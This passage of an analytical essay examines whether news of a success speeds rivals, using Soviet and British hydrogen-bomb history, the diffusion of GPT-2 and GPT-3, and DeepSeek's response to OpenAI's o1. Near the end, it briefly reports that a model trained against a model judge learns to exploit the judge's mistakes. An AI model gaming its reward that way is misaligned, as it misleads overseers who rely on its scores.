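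Readers of The Times learned only that a well-placed scientist believed such a weapon was possible. Nobody yet knew how to build one. But the speech agreed with the secret reports, and it worried the leaders of the Soviet atomic project. By 24 October Beria had put the "superbomb" on a list of questions for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had recently returned from the United States. In November Bohr told his Soviet visitor that a heavier atomic bomb would be unreasonable and that he believed a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". His answer strengthened the case for finishing the atomic bomb first, but it did not convince Moscow that the American work was imaginary.

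A small team of Soviet theorists began studying the problem in June 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs, by then back in Britain, handed over a detailed description of the Classical Super, and Stalin received a translation the following month. Soviet leaders took it as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. The government told its scientists to check the information and put off any decision to build a bomb. The description relied on an unproven assumption that a crucial stage of the explosion would work, which American calculations undermined in 1950.

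Truman's announcement on 31 January 1950 ended the delay. Senator Edwin Johnson had already revealed the American effort on television in November 1949 (Air Force Magazine, 2015), but his remark might have been loose talk, whereas a presidential order meant that the United States would spend heavily. The order also suggested that American scientists had good reason to expect success, although they did not. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the weapon at that point as "an idea without an implementation". Within four days, the Soviet atomic project's Special Committee was discussing how to speed up its own work, and on 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered the development of two designs.

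American leaders reasoned in much the same way. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Fuchs's confession, made public days after Truman's order, seemed to confirm this and helped persuade Truman to approve an all-out programme in March. Neither government had a working design, and each was hurrying partly because of the other.

### The Tube and the Layer Cake

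One of the two Soviet designs, the Tube, was a version of the Classical Super. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist, thought of the other, the Layer Cake, in the autumn of 1948 while checking the original team's calculations. He belonged to a group that the government had set up that June to check them.

Sakharov's group was not allowed to see the stolen documents. In 1949 one of the project's directors asked Beria to let the group's leader, Igor Tamm, see some measurements that spies had obtained. Beria's officials refused to show Tamm the documents but agreed to send him the numbers without naming their source. He received them on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal published similar data.

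The physicist who found a new route had not seen the American plans. This is only weak evidence that ignorance helped him. He started by checking work on the Classical Super, so he already knew that concept. Teller knew it better than anyone and still thought of something similar to the Layer Cake in 1946.

Work on the Tube continued until early 1954, about three years after the Americans had moved to another approach. The 1948 papers did contain the idea that Teller was worried about. But Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* explains that Soviet designers thought a simpler arrangement would do the same job, so they kept Fuchs's version as a backup and never analysed it. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) adds that both countries had the main ingredients of the successful design for years without realizing how to combine them. In copying American ideas, the Soviets also copied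 the Americans' mistaken judgement of which ones mattered.

The American plans still had some value to the Soviet Union. Intelligence reports first interested the government in the hydrogen bomb, and without them it might have formed its teams of theorists later. The Layer Cake was also useful. It exploded in August 1953 with a force of 400 kilotons, about 20 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, although its designers could not make it much more powerful at a reasonable cost. Goncharov argues that developing it gave the country materials and calculation methods it needed for its later bomb, and Wellerstein and Geist also doubt that it was the dead end American experts took it for.

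### What the Soviets learned from the American tests

The American test of November 1952 was the first real proof that a hydrogen bomb of nearly unlimited power was possible. It released more than 10 megatons, but the apparatus weighed some 80 tons and no aircraft could have carried it. A month later Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently tested "devices of this type", meaning the Soviet Layer Cake design, and ordered every effort to complete it.

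The American device was of a different type from the Layer Cake, the design Soviet scientists were building. Beria had correctly learned that a large hydrogen explosion was possible, but he took this as support for his own scientists' design. After the Layer Cake's success in 1953, the government ordered a larger version, partly because Sakharov had promised one too readily. Goncharov says this order diverted the theorists from better ideas, and they never tested the larger bomb. Learning that a large hydrogen explosion was possible thus led the Soviets to put more effort into a design that produced only a limited weapon.

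A second large American test, on 1 March 1954, had a very different effect. By then Soviet scientists had proved that the Tube could not work, and they were losing hope of making a much bigger Layer Cake. They had been considering a third approach since 1952. Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had sketched a version of it in January 1954, but they had not found the mechanism that would make it practical, and the difficulties they expected had made them less enthusiastic. Goncharov writes that the American test finally made it clear that an effective method existed. The two designs they had already tried were ruled out, which left only the third approach. Soviet scientists found the missing mechanism in March or April and tested the resulting bomb on 22 November 1955.

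This resembles the earlier example of a rival that has tried six of eight routes and is about to give up. News of an American success was more useful to Soviet scientists in 1954 than in 1952 because they had ruled out other designs in between. Without that work, the news would not have helped them choose a direction.

The reconstruction has weaknesses. Research moved so fast that spring that Goncharov found only one document from the period, an August progress report that helps show who contributed what. He also spent his career at the institute whose originality was in question. Holloway notes that scientists and intelligence officers in Russia have argued bitterly over who deserves credit for Soviet nuclear weapons. A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claims that a spy at Los Alamos supplied the idea for the successful Soviet bomb. According to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal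 the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008), historians call that case sketchy but worth investigating.

### The dispute over fallout

Hirsch and Mathews offer another explanation, that the American test of 1952 revealed something about how a hydrogen bomb worked as well as showing that one was possible. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris around the world, and the mixture of isotopes in it gives clues to what happened inside the bomb. Bethe told them that competent Soviet scientists could have worked out the central principle from this debris. He also thought they would then have needed about three years to design and build a bomb.

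Some American advisers had worried about this at the time. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American military research during the war, urged the Secretary of State to postpone the test. He later testified that he was sure the test had helped the Soviet Union, because a panel he chaired had learned a good deal about the type of bomb used in the first Soviet atomic test by reviewing its debris. In 1953, American analysts also used debris from the Layer Cake to estimate how much uranium it contained and to conclude that it did not use the Teller-Ulam design.

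However, Bethe said he could not prove that Soviet scientists had learned about the design from the debris, and Hirsch and Mathews acknowledge that they do not know whether Soviet scientists used the information. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argues that the evidence Hirsch and Mathews describe would not have been enough to reveal the design without a further clue. Carson Mark, who had taken over Bethe's post at Los Alamos, also doubted that Soviet scientists could have deduced the design from the debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*.

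Goncharov does not discuss the fallout directly, but the decisions he documents are very hard to reconcile with the theory. If the debris had revealed the principle in 1952 or 1953, the government would have had little reason to order a larger Layer Cake in November 1953. Zeldovich and Sakharov, who were the most likely to be told, would not have written a memo in January 1954 that lacked the key mechanism. Holloway concludes from Goncharov's evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the 1952 test, which seems right as far as the design is concerned.

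It is unclear from the documents whether debris from the March 1954 test helped Soviet scientists. Goncharov says that they studied "all the available information", which could include the debris, but they found the answer so soon after the test that they had little time for chemical analysis. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later if the United States had not tested first. He may be right even if Soviet scientists learned nothing from the debris, because the explosions themselves gave them a reason to keep looking.

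### Britain

The British government decided to develop a hydrogen bomb in 1954, when it knew that the United States had succeeded and that the Soviet Union had at least exploded the Layer Cake. History Hit's *Operation Grapple* describes British knowledge of fusion at that point as rudimentary. The British scientists at Los Alamos had left in 1946, and the United States then ended classified cooperation. The hydrogen bomb design they could have learned about at Los Alamos was the Classical Super. Their wartime experience was more useful for the fission bomb that every hydrogen bomb needs as its trigger.

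British leaders knew that others had worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb, but they still planned for the possibility that their own scientists would not do so in time. In 1955 the Prime Minister, Anthony Eden, agreed that if progress was too slow, Britain would explode a very large fission bomb and hope that observers took it for a hydrogen bomb.

Britain carried out nine nuclear explosions in the Pacific between May 1957 and September 1958 (Vaughan, 2018, *Book Review*). Newspapers hailed the first ones as hydrogen bombs. London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* says journalists must have written their stories about the second explosion before it happened, using an official briefing. Key Military's *Did Britain Dupe the World?* summarizes a claim by the academics Norman Dombey and Eric Grove that the first three devices were in fact powerful fission bombs. Whatever their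 design, none of the three reached one megaton. Britain first passed that mark in November 1957, so a rival that trusted the press would have dated the British success about six months too early.

Bethe thought that Britain, too, had found the design by studying fallout. He recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the Soviet test of November 1955, some of which the United States had given them because it wanted a second opinion. This is a second-hand memory from almost thirty years later, but it is at least based on what the scientists told him, whereas his view of the Soviet case was conjecture. British aircraft had also collected samples from American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, so the analysts may have had useful clues even earlier. If Bethe remembered correctly, the debris helped British scientists work out the design, which news of a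 successful test could not have done.

China and France make a useful comparison, because both knew that hydrogen bombs worked before they had tested even a fission bomb.

| Country | First fission test | First test of a modern type of hydrogen bomb | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
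| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

France knew that a solution existed but still took longer than the United States, which had started without that knowledge. China, which also knew, took less than a third as long as France. Bethe suggested that France was slow partly because it collected debris less effectively and received none from the Americans, and he called the Chinese speed a puzzle. Money, political priorities and when each country began serious work also affect these intervals, so nobody can calculate from them how many months debris or wartime experience saved Britain.

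Knowing that a solution existed probably mattered most to Britain in the summer of 1957. The first three explosions of its hydrogen bomb programme had fallen short of a megaton, people around the world were protesting against nuclear tests, and governments were discussing a moratorium that might stop them. Without the American and Soviet successes, the British might reasonably have concluded that they could not build a megaton bomb. Those successes gave them good reason to try again, but they still had to work out what to change.

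## GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much sooner Google and its sister company DeepMind scaled up their language models because OpenAI had already built GPT-3. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text and can then write text of its own. GPT-3 was a far larger version of GPT-2, the model OpenAI first used to experiment with secrecy.

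### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which included samples of the model's writing and its scores on standard tests. The company withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a technical paper, code for generating text and a version less than a tenth of the size. Under a policy it called "staged release", it released two larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights.

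The announcement made it fairly clear how to build such a model. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Many specialists thought there was little to protect. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some of them called the model nothing special, which suggests they learned very little from the news that it was possible.

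Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes what happened next. In late May, after about two months of work, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news articles. The team held back its largest version, as OpenAI had, but published the training code and gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email.

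In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release his copy unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using software that was new to him. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need", and that the secrecy had been part of the appeal because putting something off limits makes it more enticing. Bostrom's warning about clumsy concealment applies here, since withholding the model attracted someone who might otherwise have ignored it. OpenAI's staff failed to dissuade Leahy, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of superintelligent AI, persuaded him that releasing the copy would weaken a habit of caution that the field would need later. The copy was also much worse than GPT-2, so an outsider relying on announcements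 would have dated the first replication too early.

Two master's students at Brown University released the first public copy of similar quality on 22 August. According to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2*, the students had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. The training would have cost about 50,000 dollars at cloud prices, but Google donated the computing. OpenAI's paper gave few details of how it had cleaned its data, and its authors did not answer the students' emails, so the students devised their own cleaning rules. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the students' substitute for OpenAI's dataset almost 500,000 times a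 month.

For about half a year, withholding GPT-2 kept the finished model from people who could not train one themselves. Shevlane puts the delay for a malicious user at four to seven months and calls the policy a partial success, since several groups chose to hold back their own models. The policy did much less to slow capable researchers. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

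These replications provide little evidence about the confirmation effect. The students knew that GPT-2 existed, but they also had OpenAI's paper, its smaller models and another team's training code. With only the samples, they probably would not have come close to replicating it in six months. Even with this help, replicators had to work out missing details themselves. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a replicator's account of the work, describes many undocumented problems with Google's specialised chips that took trial and error to solve.

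### How Cottier chose his cases

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI again withheld the weights, but this time it sold access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to the model and receive its replies.

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, tried to explain how models of this kind spread from one developer to another. It took roughly 500 hours of research, most of it between April and August 2022. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used all of its parameters for every word, learned by predicting text, and needed at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven were similar to GPT-3 or better. The other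 two were clearly weaker, but he thought them instructive. One was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips.

This choice of cases leaves out developers that kept quiet. The sample would omit a company that read about GPT-3 and decided not to compete, which could make the news look more persuasive than it was. It would also omit a company that already had a similar model in secret, which could make GPT-3 look further ahead of its rivals than it was.

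Cottier also interviewed or emailed about 30 people, of whom about 17 had experience developing large language models and the rest were AI governance researchers. He found no sign that anyone had stolen a GPT-3-like model. Two security specialists at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, could not recall a real theft of any AI model, though a successful thief might have left no trace. Espionage, which makes the Soviet case hard to interpret, is therefore a less likely explanation here.

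Most of the developers who followed GPT-3 built larger models, built models for other languages, or used different training methods rather than copying it exactly. The first successful direct replication was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. It scored about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3 on average, just within Cottier's limit for an equally good model.

Meta's project took only about 78 days, including 33 days of training, and its paper appeared about four months later. Those dates imply that Meta began almost a year and a half after OpenAI's paper. For most of the two-year gap, then, a company that could have replicated GPT-3 was doing something else, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-3 was very difficult to copy.

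### Why compute and publicity both came first

Cottier identified access to computing power, or compute, as the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that the total, including experiments and failed attempts, was $49 million. Meta's replication cost about $6 million in total, partly because newer chips were far more efficient. In a typical project of this kind, compute made up about 87 per cent of the combined cost of compute and salaries. The next obstacle was finding engineers who could keep a training run working across a very large number of chips.

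He separately ranked the factors that made a project easier or more likely but were not essential to it. He put publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, donated compute second, and free software for training large models third.

The two rankings are compatible because they apply to different developers. EleutherAI had read about GPT-3 and borrowed settings from the published paper, but it still lacked the chips it needed. Google and DeepMind had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's judgement, they lacked only the insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. That puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", since they could do the work but had not decided to.

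Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. He found no significant effect on Google or DeepMind from anything OpenAI published about GPT-3 apart from the central insight. If he is right, these two companies come closest of the followers to showing what a rival gains from learning only that something works.

GPT-3's success showed other developers that its capabilities were possible and that they could pursue them by spending more on a familiar kind of model. OpenAI researchers had already pointed in that direction in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, with a study of "scaling laws", which described how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and compute grow.

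### The 11-month estimate

Cottier wanted to judge how surprising GPT-3 was. He combined three estimates to work out when people, just before it appeared, would have expected a model of its scale.

He began with the growth of compute. Using a database from the research group Epoch, he fitted five trend lines to models published before GPT-3 and extended them to the amount of compute used to train it. The line he trusted most, for language models over the whole deep-learning period, reached that amount in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3 appeared. The others gave delays of 9, 22, 33 and 75 months, and his weighted average was about 25 months. He thought this was probably too long, because the trends describe typical models and GPT-3 was exceptionally expensive.

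Individual models had often used ten times as much compute as the trend line predicted, so he next estimated when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date was late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3 was published. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to answering the right question.

The last estimate came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher remarked that GPT-3 had probably led other laboratories to move in the same direction about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

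| Estimate | Months early | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth of compute | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the same growth | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's remark | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 10.9 |

Cottier reported that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months. Two of the three estimates behind that figure, 2 months and 25 months, lie outside the interval. The 2-month estimate has the most weight, and taken alone it would mean that GPT-3 was hardly early.

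The interval is also too narrow on Cottier's own assumptions. He allowed roughly ten months either side of each estimate, based on the standard deviation of the trend-line results. But if errors follow a normal distribution, one standard deviation either side covers about 68 per cent of cases, not 90. Correcting this widens the combined interval to about 1 to 21 months, even if the three estimates are independent. Cottier acknowledges that they are not, since two use the same data, and that the interval should probably be wider.

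He also excluded the 75-month result from the standard deviation as an outlier, but kept it in the average. Excluding it from both would reduce the final figure from 11 months to about 9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about the weights, which he chose using his own judgement.

### From 11 months to six

Cottier estimated how much GPT-3 sped up rivals by starting with the 11 months and adjusting it based on what people told him, although how early a model arrives is not the same as how much it speeds up rivals. His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

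Cottier lowered the figure partly because large developers had been increasingly interested in language models since 2018, and partly because of a conversation with Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on them. Turc thought researchers in the field had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Cottier widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans.

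DeepMind provides the best evidence both for and against a large effect. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, well before the GPT-3 paper. They wanted the models for AI safety research. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind trained the resulting model, Gopher, in November and December 2020. It had 280 billion parameters and outperformed GPT-3.

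The programme was already under way, so GPT-3 can only have made it larger or faster, which is what "organizational push" seems to describe. Like Ovadya and Whittlestone's scammer, DeepMind's researchers may have had to convince their superiors, and a competitor's demonstration would have strengthened their case for more chips.

Turc's evidence about Google is a weaker objection than it first appears. Turc also told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to train a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether doing so would have been a priority. These statements can both be true if the engineers already believed in scale and the people setting priorities did not. In that case, what the engineers found surprising would be weak evidence of how far GPT-3 changed Google's plans.

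Nobody else announced a GPT-3-like model until the South Korean company Naver did, a year after OpenAI's paper. Cottier considers a year more than enough time to build one, so he infers that the projects that followed probably began after the paper came out. This inference is reasonable for most of them, but it would be wrong for DeepMind, which had started earlier and kept its model secret until December 2021.

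Cottier could not tell what kind of information produced the acceleration. Researchers at rival companies may have heard about GPT-3 before OpenAI published it, read the paper in May, or noticed the excitement in the summer. Irving did not specify which he meant. If private conversations were the main cause, then the six months resulted from a leak as much as from the announcement, and OpenAI could not have avoided the effect just by not publishing the paper.

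### The paper in May and the demonstrations in July

OpenAI tried to keep the GPT-3 paper from attracting attention. Shevlane found that the paper was written to avoid hype and discussed the model's weaknesses, and OpenAI did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. At first this seems to have worked. On a scale where the busiest week counts as 100, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 from the paper's publication on 28 May until 11 July, then reached 100 in the week of 19 July.

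In July, people with API access began posting examples of what the model could do. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, and the posts that attracted the most interest showed the model writing working computer code. Anyone could see that this was impressive without understanding a table of test scores.

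Specialists at Google and DeepMind could have learned what they needed from the paper in May, but executives, investors and governments may not have recognised what the model could do until the demonstrations in July. To the extent that the demonstrations only publicised results already in the paper, they were an attention hazard. But they probably also changed some people's beliefs about the model's abilities, because watching it write a program is more convincing than reading that it performs well on average.

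The dates don't show whether the events of May or July mattered more to DeepMind. Cottier thinks that a developer with experience of GPT-2-sized models could have matched GPT-3 in about four months, including the time to evaluate and publish it. Gopher's training began in November, so a decision in either May or July could have influenced it.

### Months of silence before the papers

Both companies also waited months before publishing papers on their models. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. He allows three months for testing and writing, which leaves an avoidable delay of four months. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher 12 months after training ended, so with the same allowance he puts the avoidable delay at nine months. The GPT-3 figure is less certain because its training date is a guess, whereas DeepMind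 reported when it trained Gopher.

OpenAI seems to have delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of caution. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the delay was due to concerns about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), but that a few months hardly counted. The same person found the wait nerve-racking because another group might have published first. DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less clear. Irving said that DeepMind withheld the weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier speculates that it delayed the paper for the same reason.

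Cottier believes that both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate by how much. His other figures imply a limit for GPT-3. Postponing an announcement can't slow a rival by more time than the announcement would have saved it, because the rival would have got there anyway. Cottier's lowest estimate is that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by one month, in which case OpenAI's four-month delay held them back by a month at most. If GPT-3 sped them up by six months, his central estimate, the delay could have held them back for the full four.

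The delays also distort the public record. DeepMind had finished Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, but outsiders did not learn of it until a year and a half after that paper. Anyone who used the two publication dates to estimate how far DeepMind was behind would have arrived at more than twice those seven months.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The study does not rule out either end of the interval of 1 to 18 months. At one month, GPT-3 would have made almost no difference to its strongest rivals. At 18 months, its effect would be comparable to the time many historians think espionage saved the Soviet Union on the atomic bomb. The central figure of six months depends heavily on how Cottier chose to adjust his starting point.

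Cottier consulted roughly 30 people but cites only three on whether GPT-3 accelerated other developers. Irving had worked on Gopher at DeepMind, Turc had left Google, and the anonymous researcher belonged to neither company. The anonymous researcher also said it was "a bit hard to know for sure". That person's remark supplied a fifth of the weight in the 11-month figure. Cottier then derived the six-month figure from the 11-month one and used the same remark as evidence for it, so the two figures are not independent. The study also contains no budgets or meeting minutes from before May 2020.

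Cottier acknowledges most of this. He warns that many of his estimates span an order of magnitude and that he is generalising from a few cases in one narrow field. He also says many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence. His numbers are useful mainly because they make his reasoning easy to check and dispute.

The study gives reasonable support to the modest claim that news of a success can speed up even very well-resourced rivals. Irving's first-hand account describes an effect on a company that already had the skills and money and had started work. That counts against the view that leading developers learn nothing new from announcements.

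The GPT-3 case gives much less support to any general rule about how many months an announcement saves other developers. GPT-3 appeared when several companies could afford to train such a model but had not made it a priority, and when the methods were largely public. Cottier thinks OpenAI got there first mainly because it was willing to spend the money. Once rivals have committed to scaling, news that a larger model works better changes fewer of their decisions.

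## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it

OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, showed companies already building ever larger models another way to use computing power. It wrote out a long series of intermediate steps before answering and solved far more hard mathematics and programming problems than OpenAI's earlier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, 130 days later and explained how it had trained the model.

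How well this case supports Wiener depends on how much OpenAI gave away and on what DeepSeek was already doing.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem. Researchers had known since 2022 that a model often answers better when told to think step by step. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI added the claim that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at reasoning this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

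*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) backed the claim with test results. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, the existing model GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent and o1 averaged 74 per cent. Two charts showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly, one as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning and the other as the model used more on each answer. Customers could use only a weaker early version, o1-preview, which scored about 45 per cent, so rivals could test only part of the claim themselves.

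OpenAI did not explain its algorithm, its rewards or its training data. It showed users a model-written summary instead of o1's raw chains of thought. It said it had weighed factors including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. However, it published o1-preview's chains of thought for a few difficult problems, so rivals had some examples of what they were trying to produce.

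| What OpenAI disclosed | Grade of information | What a rival still had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| o1 solved 74 per cent of AIME problems | existence | how to do it |
| Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought produced the gain | direction | the algorithm, rewards and data |
| Accuracy rose with more training and with longer answers | existence and direction | how much of each to buy, and how to use it |
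| A few chains of thought from o1-preview | direction, with a hint of method | how to make a model write them |
| Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised the AIME score to 93 per cent | direction, for an optional extra | how to train the scoring function |

The information in the second row was probably the most useful to rivals. Few announcements name the technique so plainly, and rivals could learn from a single sentence that the capability existed and roughly how to reach it. o1 is therefore a poor test of how much it helps rivals to know only that a capability exists.

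The chart of answering time didn't show how o1 used the extra computing power. A model can write one longer chain of thought, write many answers and choose the best, or search through possible next steps as a chess program does. For an international programming contest, OpenAI had a version of o1 write many candidate programs and picked 50 for each problem, partly with a learned scoring function. This earned 213 points, compared with 156 for picking at random. A rival could reasonably but wrongly have concluded from these results that o1 relied mainly on search and scoring.

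In OpenAI's talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), posted on 4 October, after the launch, three of the researchers behind o1 discussed how reinforcement learning had led the model to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors. OpenAI had already made both points in its announcement.

Rivals had also heard about the project before September. The press had reported on it under the code names Q\* in November 2023 and Strawberry in July 2024. A company that believed the first reports had about ten months' warning that OpenAI was making progress on mathematical reasoning. But the reports were unconfirmed, and a research director who wanted money for a similar project would have faced the same doubts that Beria had about his spies. After 12 September the director could show the board a working model. Some rivals may have started earlier because of the rumours, and counting days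 from the launch would make them look faster than they were.

### The first followers

| Release | Date | Days after o1 | What the developer provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | a chatbot with visible reasoning |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | by 27 November 2024 | at most 76 | model weights |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | model weights and a technical report |

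The dates for the two DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek's release pages. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team, *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024), gives only the month, but Willison had written about the model in *QwQ* (2024) by 27 November. A third Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a report on its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in January 2025. The report's subtitle, "Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs", suggests that Moonshot had taken the same general approach.

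The figure of 69 days exaggerates how quickly DeepSeek caught up. DeepSeek claimed only that R1-Lite matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests, and o1-preview was much weaker than the model whose scores OpenAI had advertised. R1-Lite had fewer parameters than R1, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Outsiders could send it up to 50 messages a day, but Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that it came without a model card or details of its training.

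R1 was a much closer match. It solved 79.8 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, while a version of o1 dated 17 December solved 79.2 per cent. DeepSeek was 34 days behind that version and 130 days behind OpenAI's September report of a 74 per cent score. The longer gap is the better measure, because rivals learned in September that such scores were possible.

There is less evidence about Alibaba. Willison thought QwQ was "clearly inspired" by o1, but he didn't attribute that view to the company. ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) reported that Alibaba released the model without a research paper. DeepSeek later trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone and reached about the same scores as QwQ, with 47 per cent on the AIME against QwQ's 50. So Alibaba could have built QwQ without copying anybody's outputs, although this doesn't show how it actually built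 the model.

### What DeepSeek had to work out

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the work by a developer that followed OpenAI. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version later that year. Although DeepSeek is describing its own success, the paper also reports several failures, which show what OpenAI's announcement had left out.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by giving it problems with checkable answers. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known one or ran the model's code against test cases. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Training then made the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely, using the score

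A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the reward for one answer. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, ignoring a small extra reward for laying out the answer properly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek calls this algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The standard alternative needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will do. GRPO saves that expense by comparing the answers with one another.

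DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 15.6 per cent on the AIME at the start of training and 77.9 per cent after 10,400 steps. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning, but during training its answers grew longer and more often included checks and revisions of earlier steps.

DeepSeek had first tried the same procedure on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. The scoring rule may also keep a weak model from improving, because if all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. DeepSeek got large gains only when it moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. OpenAI had not said how large a model the technique required, so a rival that tried it only on small models could have concluded that it did not work.

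DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning as well as the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether one was correct. A second model could judge the steps, but the model being trained would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For reasoning tasks, they decided against using models as judges and relied on fixed rules.

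Then there was tree search, the technique that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to play Go. DeepSeek hoped to improve answers by exploring many possible continuations of each one. But text allows vastly more continuations than a board game does, and when the researchers limited the search it got stuck on mediocre answers. It also depended on a second model that could judge partial answers, which they found difficult to train. This is the mistake that OpenAI's chart invited, since tree search is one way of spending more computing power on an answer. (DeepSeek says AlphaGo inspired the attempt and does not mention the chart.)

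Getting from R1-Zero to a usable product took more stages. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek collected thousands of its correct answers, had people and another model rewrite some of them in clearer language, and trained on the result. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek could safely use learned reward models for style and helpfulness only after the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust.

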